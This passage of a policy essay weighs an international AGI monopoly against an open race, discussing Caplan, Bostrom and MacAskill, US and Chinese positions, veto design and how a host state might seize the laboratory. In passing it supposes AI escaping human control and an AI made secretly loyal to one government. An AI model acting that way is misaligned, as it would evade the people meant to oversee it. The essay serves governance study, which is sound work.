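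Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in it. It could try to raise them without foreign influences, but a closed country falls behind freer rivals. So the regime must let its future leaders learn from abroad, and some of them may then lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of anything better.

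Caplan also warns against any technology that makes succession easier. Advanced AI might be one, because a ruler could leave behind systems trained to carry out his wishes. In his draft treaty for Forethought, MacAskill addresses this by saying that the project's AI should not be loyal to any single person or country.

In Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He suggests that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". He admits that his figure involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

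He was not discussing an AI monopoly, so that 5% is not an estimate of its risk. His comparison also depends on thinking that the other dangers are small. The book containing his chapter covers many catastrophes, including AI, but only nuclear war made him hesitate. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone could accept his whole account of totalitarianism and still prefer to unite.

A joint AI developer would also control much less than a world government, at least at first, since it would have no police or schools. One reader of the 2005 post added that under a world government, a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemies to use as an excuse for emergency powers, as dictators often do. This is a fair point about how dictators rise, but the lack of foreign enemies would not help much once a dictator was in power.

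The Cato Institute objects to world government partly because people could not "vote with their feet" against it. Scientists in a captured AI laboratory would have a similar problem, since they could resign but could not take their skills to a competitor with better intentions.

### Locking in a bad design

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, ask whether one central body or many separate ones should make the rules for AI. They find that a central body can be unusually powerful. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking the World Trade Organization's rules.

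The same power makes a central body more dangerous if it goes wrong. Lobbyists need to influence only one body, which can make capture cheaper. A public failure could discredit later, better plans. A body that survived but worked poorly could do just as much harm by blocking a replacement. Cihon and colleagues conclude that locking in a bad structure may be worse than having many overlapping institutions.

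They are writing about bodies that make rules, but a joint developer with a monopoly could make the problem worse. If the MAGIC laboratory's search for provably safe models failed, the ban would stop anyone else from trying a different method on a model above the limit. The members could therefore suffer from a bad design even if nobody captured the laboratory.

Cihon and colleagues also argue that having many bodies may not be safer. A powerful state can send experts to every meeting, while a poor one cannot, so the powerful state may capture several small organisations more easily than one large one. They think the danger of rigidity depends mostly on design, and that expiry dates or regular renegotiation can reduce it. But an expiry date is useful only if the leading state loses something when the treaty lapses. If that state has the best AI and the others have nothing, it may welcome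 the treaty's end.

### Bostrom's case for open investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would rather let companies develop AGI and sell shares worldwide. Governments, pension funds, charities and individuals could invest, including those in rival countries, perhaps with any one country's holdings capped at 20%. Some shares could carry more votes than others. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies for safety but promise not to nationalise them.

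Bostrom thinks property law, which courts and investors already understand, might be more reliable than rules invented for AGI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a personal reason to defend the companies. An American politician with savings in one of them would lose money if the government seized it, and a Chinese investor would gain from its success. The plan would not have to wait for a treaty, because some of the main AI developers and chip companies already sell shares to the public.

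The companies could also put data centres in several countries and give foreign governments cryptographic keys. Each government would regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only if enough messages arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, no single government could stop the data centres, but any six could by withholding their messages, because only three would remain.

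Bostrom does not choose between one AGI company and several, but the choice matters a great deal here. If there were several, a government mistreated by one company could turn to another, and capturing one would not give anyone control of all advanced AI. If the United States helped one company buy its competitors and denied chips to the rest, it would create another monopoly with many of the same dangers.

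Even with several companies, the host government would keep a lot of power. Bostrom expects it might restrict sales of the best AI abroad for national security. China might therefore continue its own programme however many American shares it owned. Open investment might make the race less intense but would not end it.

Bostrom argues that his plan would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude almost 96% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He roughly estimates a coefficient of 0.96 for a national project and 0.90 to 0.92 for shares spread like the world's existing stock holdings. That is an improvement, but both distributions would be extremely unequal. Taxes on the profits would spread the benefits further, but not the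 votes.

MacAskill and Hadshar would not trust companies with this much power. They point out that nobody designed corporate boards to govern a world power, and that a chief executive with advanced AI might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Bostrom would answer that a company still has to obey its government, so neither can easily act alone, but this safeguard is useful only while the two disagree.

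### Domination without a monopoly

Supporters of a joint developer reply that refusing to create one would not preserve a balance of power. One company might pull ahead of the others, or the United States might take over its companies and build AGI by itself. In either case, foreign governments would have no votes, no keys to the model weights and no switches in the data centres. If that is the alternative, even a flawed international project could make dictatorship less likely.

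MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the developer least likely to rule the world, because its government could take control. But they expect the government would then run the project itself, after setting it up in a hurry and without partners. An international agreement made earlier might at least give other countries some say.

They illustrate the benefit with a simple model, much like the earlier calculation with nine leaders. If each of four leaders independently had a 20% chance of wanting a dictatorship, and all four had to agree to it, the chance of a dictatorship would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This is a good argument for sharing control, but not for a joint developer that one state can direct.

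MacAskill and Hadshar observe that if one country were developing AGI alone, others might force it to share the model weights by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. They think such threats would be somewhat less likely against an international project, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might control the entire chip supply chain. But a state that captured the project would gain these advantages too, so it could be harder to stop than if it had built AGI by itself.

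### Losing control in a race

A race could also end with nobody in control. As Bostrom explains, a developer with a less careful rival close behind may not dare to stop and test new safeguards. A monopoly would remove that pressure. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

This reply has force even if capture is quite likely. If AI escaped human control and killed everyone, it would hardly matter which government had owned the laboratory. A dictatorship might last a very long time, but people would still be alive and might one day overthrow it. Whoever captured the monopoly would also have a selfish reason to develop AI carefully, because they would want systems that obeyed them. Without rivals, they could take their time.

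One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's essay argued for avoiding any single point of failure, so that the world could survive several institutions going wrong at once. That makes sense if the main danger is a captured government or laboratory, but less sense if a single accident could kill everyone, because each additional laboratory adds another place for one to happen.

### The checks that partners would demand

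MacAskill also expects the partners in a coalition to insist on checks and balances, because each would fear being at another's mercy. They would negotiate before closing their own programmes, while the leader still wanted their money, scientists or chip-making equipment. They could refuse to join unless they got shared control over the model weights or the power to switch off data centres.

Intelsat gives this reply some support, because before joining, the Europeans obtained a promise to renegotiate. But they kept developing their own technology in the meantime, whereas members of an AI monopoly would have to rely on safeguards that still worked after they had lost their bargaining power.

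A switch is better than a promise in this respect because it does not depend on anyone's goodwill later. Even so, the leader might copy the model weights or secretly build a data centre without a switch, so the partners would need inspectors who could find out in time.

### A break-even calculation

The two sides are comparing dangers that nobody can measure, but invented numbers can show what they disagree about. Suppose that a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled AI would cost 100, and that one state or company using AI to dominate everyone would cost 60. Without a monopoly, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the chance of domination is 15%. The expected cost is:

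0.20 × 100 + 0.15 × 60 = 29

With a monopoly, suppose the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. If the chance of capture is *q*, the expected cost is:

0.08 × 100 + *q* × 60 = 8 + 60*q*

The two losses are equal when *q*, the risk of capture, is 35%, so the monopoly is better if the risk is lower. If we ignore the chance of domination without a monopoly, the loss from having none falls from 29 to 20, and the break-even risk falls to 20%. People who compare a captured monopoly with a world of free and equal competitors ignore that chance, so their standard is too strict if domination could happen anyway.

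The answer is sensitive to the other numbers as well. Each row below changes only what it describes, except the last.

| Assumption | Break-even risk of capture |
|---|---:|
| Original numbers | 35% |
| No chance of domination without a monopoly | 20% |
| Domination and capture cost as much as catastrophe | 27% |
| The monopoly reduces catastrophe only to 15% | 23% |
| Catastrophe is 10% without a monopoly and 4% with one | 25% |
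| Catastrophe is 10% without a monopoly and 8% with one; domination without one is 5%; domination and capture each cost 100 | 7% |

Almost every input is disputed. Caplan would presumably put the chance of an AI catastrophe far below 20%, while many supporters of a monopoly would put it higher. The fall to 8% is also uncertain. MacAskill himself says that bureaucratic incompetence in an international project could lead to AI taking over. The 15% depends largely on whether AI improves fast enough for one developer to leave all the others behind.

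Rating the harm at 60 is partly a moral judgement. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may think almost any dictatorship is much better than extinction, while someone who thinks about the next million years may see little difference if the dictatorship never ends. The calculation also assumes that capture is equally bad with and without a monopoly, although a captor with no surviving rivals might be worse.

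Governments would also disagree about how bad capture would be, because one of them might be the captor. Suppose the leading AI power accepts all the original probabilities but expects that it alone could capture the monopoly, and counts that as no loss. Its expected loss inside the monopoly is then only 8, however high the risk of capture. It would want to join on terms that the other members should refuse.

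## How much influence could be conceded

The leading AI powers and the other members can agree on terms only if the least influence Washington and Beijing would accept is no more than the monopoly can concede while still ending the race, stopping unsafe development, keeping any one state from gaining control and sharing the benefits. At present Washington opposes any such body, and Beijing suspects that a slowdown would favour the United States. A serious accident could change both positions, and the other members would then need to know what they could safely offer.

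### What Washington has said

The United States objects to any binding international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his name for AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management.

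Much of the objection is about China. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that in September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hurried safety laws would make the United States lose the race. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Views like Cruz's matter because 34 senators can block a treaty.

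A government that thinks this way puts a very high value on its own programme. In the earlier bargaining example, a leader that valued going it alone at 130 would reject any terms the others could offer, and the Trump administration talks like such a leader.

The United States is also getting one of the benefits of an international project, a more secure supply of chips, without giving any other country a vote. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting sensitive technology and AI supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The partners included Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, four of the eight countries that would share power with the United States in MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI. He counted a secure chip supply among the main reasons for the United States to accept partners.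 The United States now has less reason to offer votes in exchange for that supply, although the Netherlands, the only source of the most advanced chip-making machines, did not sign.

### What Beijing has said

Chinese leaders speak more readily about the dangers of AI, but they don't want to slow down either. CBS News reports that President Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" and said a month later that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. Yet his government has rejected calls for a slower pace. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says the government sees these calls as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

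That suspicion has some basis. When Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies. A pause on those terms would leave the United States in first place.

American chip policy supports the same conclusion. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November the US government tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A Chinese official could reasonably expect an American-led monopoly to treat AI systems the same way, giving China only older ones.

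MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, would let members buy advanced chips. China might value that more than a share of the profits, but it would have to rely on the US government, which now withholds those chips, to keep the promise.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or grand agreement might be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and their government. She would start with sharing advice on cybersecurity and keeping AI out of terrorists' hands. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggests that each country reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. These ideas don't require anyone to concede influence, but they wouldn't end the AI race.

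### China's own organisation

China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the 29. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) reports that the organization had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to ratify.

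The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) will help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research projects, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). At its first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

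China's choice to build its own body resembles its founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank after years of frustration at the IMF. But the new organisation is weak evidence about the terms China would accept in a monopoly, because members do not have to close their AI programmes. Its leadership and governance were also still unsettled in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Still, China's decision to build it suggests that Beijing will not settle for the role MacAskill offers it, as a later investor in a group of American allies.

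### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

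Even a warning channel takes work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He thinks a likely incident is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

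After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

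These promises come without inspectors or penalties. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Still, the promises' form is a clue to what the two governments might accept later. As in MIRI's council of two, both took on the same commitment at the same time, and neither submitted to a third party's judgement.

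Even if the United States and China came to fear AI more than they feared each other, the United States would probably still refuse to let other countries outvote it on anything vital, and China would probably want every right the United States had. Giving both the same veto could satisfy these demands, as long as the vetoes did not destroy the ban.

### Privileges, decision by decision

The table considers what would happen if a single state held each kind of power over each decision.

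| Decision | Blocking power | Directing power | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sites | Tolerable once the first sites are well spread | One state could gather the chips at home and control the result | A site outside the rules is a national programme |
| Contracts | Tolerable, but slow | Mostly a matter of money, except for chips and the company that trains the AI | Costs money; dangerous for the same two contracts |
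| Budget | Tolerable if the old budget continues; otherwise a tool for extortion | One state could starve the inspectors | Paying less is unfair but harmless |
| Director | Tolerable if a deputy can keep the laboratory safe meanwhile | A loyal director would give one state daily control | Staff who answer only to their own government could take the technology home |
| Pace of training | Adds a brake | One state could order a dangerous run | The race continues |
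| Release | Adds a brake, but can hold back benefits | One state could release an unsafe system, or supply only its friends | One state could use the system before the rest |
| Goals given to the AI | Tolerable if no system runs without agreed goals | The AI could serve one government | A private version could serve one government |
| Access to model weights | Tolerable; keeps the weights locked up | One state could take a copy | One state has a copy |
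| Inspection | Removes the ban for whoever can refuse inspectors | Inspectors could become one state's spies | Removes the ban for that state |
| Enforcement | A veto on penalties against oneself removes the ban | One state could punish rivals and spare friends | Removes the ban for that state |
| Amendment | Tolerable for new powers; harmful if it stops the training limit from falling | One state could rewrite every other rule | A state could ignore the lower limits that safety later requires |

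Letting the strongest members direct the monopoly is dangerous in almost every area, and exempting them from its rules is dangerous nearly as often. Letting them block a decision is safe wherever it is safe for the members to fail to agree. A blocked training run only makes the laboratory wait, but a blocked inspection could let someone train a forbidden system undetected.

The treaty can therefore make many vetoes harmless by specifying what happens when the members disagree. Inspections could go ahead unless every member voted to cancel them. The limit on outside training could fall by a fixed proportion each year unless the members agreed to keep it where it was.

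In 1995, the World Trade Organization reversed its rule on disputes so that a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. The losing country can no longer block a ruling alone. But appointing new appeal judges still required every member's approval. The United States withheld its approval, and from December 2019 too few judges were left to hear appeals. An AI treaty with automatic penalties would have the same weakness if a leading power could veto the appointment of inspectors or judges.

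Some privileges do little harm to the other members. Intelsat bought most of its satellites from American companies, and the other members still got a working system. A joint developer could likewise promise the United States a large share of the orders for buildings, cables and generators. It could not concede the contract for training the AI as freely, because the company that wins it handles the model weights every day.

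A veto on release is safe for the world but can be unfair to poorer members. Suppose the laboratory produces a system that diagnoses tuberculosis well, and one leading power blocks its release until Brazil and India take that power's side in a trade dispute. That power would be using its veto to direct the two countries. The members could require a second state to support any veto that lasts longer than six months. This would make blackmail harder, but it would also make the veto less effective when only one government had noticed a real danger.

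The AI's goals need more protection than an ordinary policy. If a state could secretly make the AI loyal to itself, later votes might have little effect, since the same AI could be guarding the laboratory's computers and helping to design its own successor. Members would need experts who could examine the training, because a published list of goals does not show whether the finished system has them.

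The two governments would probably resist inspection most, but there is room for compromise. To check a limit on computation, inspectors need to know how many chips a data centre has and how heavily they have been used. They don't need to read the military plans or company secrets held there. Members could therefore keep the right to hide such secrets but give up the right to refuse inspectors.

For enforcement, the members could adopt a rule the great powers agreed on at Yalta, that a party to a dispute would abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. An accused state would have no vote on whether it had broken the treaty or on the first penalties, such as losing access to the laboratory's systems. Giving nuclear powers a veto over military penalties alone would concede little, because nobody could force them to accept such penalties anyway.

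The United States and China could thus each have a veto over new training runs, release, goals, the movement of model weights and the choice of director. They would have no veto over inspections or first penalties, and neither could direct the laboratory alone. This satisfies a government that mainly fears what others might do to it, but offers nothing to one that wants to win. The United States would also have to let China halt the only laboratory allowed to build advanced AI.

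### When the host seizes the laboratory

Even if the voting rules work, the host government could declare an emergency and take over the site once the laboratory has built a system far better than any other. MacAskill proposes shared off-switches, divided keys and dispersed data centres to prevent this, although half of his project's computing power would be in the United States.

A seizure might take the form of a secret legal order rather than an invasion. In his plan, a private company would build the AI, so an American president could order the company to hand over the model weights and tell no one. The atomic planners of 1946 relied on a seizure being an unmistakable warning, but a secret order would give no warning unless foreign staff or inspectors saw what was happening and could report it.

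**Off-switches** can work in two ways. The simpler kind shuts down a data centre on command, but the host could defeat it by cutting the cable that carries the command. With the stronger kind, the chips need regular permission to keep running, like the signed messages in Bostrom's plan. If the host cut the cable, the chips would stop when their last permission ran out.

The stronger kind has to be built deep into the chips, or the host's engineers could remove it. Chip makers have been reluctant to do this. Nvidia's security chief wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should have none, because criminals or hostile governments might find a way to use the switches.

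Even a perfect switch would protect only the chips that had it. If American officials got a copy of the weights, they could move it to ordinary commercial data centres, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

**Divided keys** are meant to prevent that copy. The mathematics is sound and fairly simple. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the number *k* in an equation such as:

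y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The *a* numbers are random and secret, and each of nine founders receives one point on the curve. Just as two points fix a straight line, six points fix this curve, so any six founders can work out *k*. Five founders together learn nothing about *k*, which is exactly true because the real method does its arithmetic with remainders. A host with one point would need five more to work out *k*.

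But the key protects the weights only while they are encrypted, and the laboratory has to decrypt them to use the system. Some processors reduce this danger by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside the chip, but they are much less reliable when an attacker has physical access to the machine. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. They showed that such keys could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

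A government would have more money and time than a university laboratory, so divided keys cannot yet be relied on to stop a host that controls the building. Better chips might change that, but the members would have to trust whoever designed and made them, which for most AI chips would again be an American company.

How dispersed data centres would help depends on what each one holds. If each member's site had a complete copy of the model, the host could not keep the system to itself. But every extra site would be another place to steal the model from, and a seizure would restart the AI race with all the competitors much further ahead.

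The members could instead split the model so that no site ever held all of it. If the first half ran near Washington and the second half near London, a host that seized its half could not use it immediately. The split would make the model slower. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to cross that distance through glass fibre, so the round trip would add about 60 milliseconds for each word or piece of a word that the AI produces. One user would get at most 16 or 17 pieces a second. That is acceptable for many purposes, especially as the system could serve other users at the same time. Training a model across an ocean is harder, because the sites have to exchange far more data.

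Splitting the model would protect the other founders for a while, but probably not permanently. The host would still have many of the scientists and half of the weights, and it could train a replacement for the missing half. It would also have half of the project's chips. If the eight other founders divided the rest equally, each would have 6.25%, an eighth of the American share. Together they could match the United States if they reacted quickly and none of them made a separate deal.

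How much that time is worth depends on how fast AI improves. Trade sanctions or a challenge in the host's own courts might work within a year or two. If the system could transform the host's military strength in a few weeks, these measures would come too late, and the others might have no options left but sabotage or war.

In this scenario, the host's half of the data centres matters more than its 52% of the votes. A state with no privileges could carry out the same seizure if it held the chips and the staff. The other members should therefore bargain harder over sites, model weights and personnel than over board seats. They could insist, for example, that no country with large computing power of its own may hold a complete set of weights. A neutral site such as Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, would make a seizure by a great power much more visible, because that power would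 have to send forces abroad.

Getting Washington to accept this would be hard. MacAskill recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States, so that Washington cannot bargain with them one at a time. The Europeans did this before Intelsat.

### An end date for privileges

A temporary privilege is easier to accept than a permanent one, and Intelsat's American majority did end within nine years. Its members expected the American lead to fade, however. The American lead in computing power is growing, and the earlier example shows how this affects the bargain. There the leader gets 62 from the monopoly with privileges worth 17, and 45 with equal votes. Its choice when the privileges end depends on what it could get alone by then:

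| What the leader could get alone on that date | If it keeps its privileges | If they end |
|---:|---|---|
| 40 | It stays | It stays |
| 60 | It stays | It leaves |
| 80 | It leaves | It leaves |

An end date is therefore believable only if the leader will be weaker outside the monopoly by then. The value of its outside option has to fall from 60 to below 45. Besides setting the date, the treaty would have to move chips, data centres and experienced staff out of the leader's territory during the privileged period. The privileges could shrink at the same rate, so that the leader lost votes each time a new data centre opened abroad.

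The leader would foresee the cut in its privileges and might delay the new data centres. The treaty could discourage delay by forbidding the laboratory to start its next, larger training run until both the transfer and the cut were complete. A leader that wanted better AI would then have to give up some control to get it. This works only if the leader has really closed its national programme.

MacAskill's draft treaty counts its five-year deadline from the creation of AGI, and if necessary an expert committee would decide when that had happened. A leading country that liked the interim terms would put the committee under great pressure to keep ruling that AGI had not yet been created. Five years after AGI is also late. If AGI gave its controller the means to dominate everyone else, it would probably do so before the privileges ran out, so they should end before the laboratory tries to build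 a system that could have this effect.

Tying votes to use, as Intelsat did after 1973, would be no better. American companies might well be the largest users of a joint AI developer for years, which would increase the American vote. That vote would need a low cap, such as 40%, or a lower one if important decisions needed only a small majority.

The United States and China could find it easier to agree on an end date for the privileges if they disagree about how strong each will be by then. McGuire says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Washington might accept an end date because it expects to be strong enough to win a renewal, while Beijing might accept the privileges because it expects to be an equal by the time they end. At least one government would be wrong, and it might realise this and leave before the end date.
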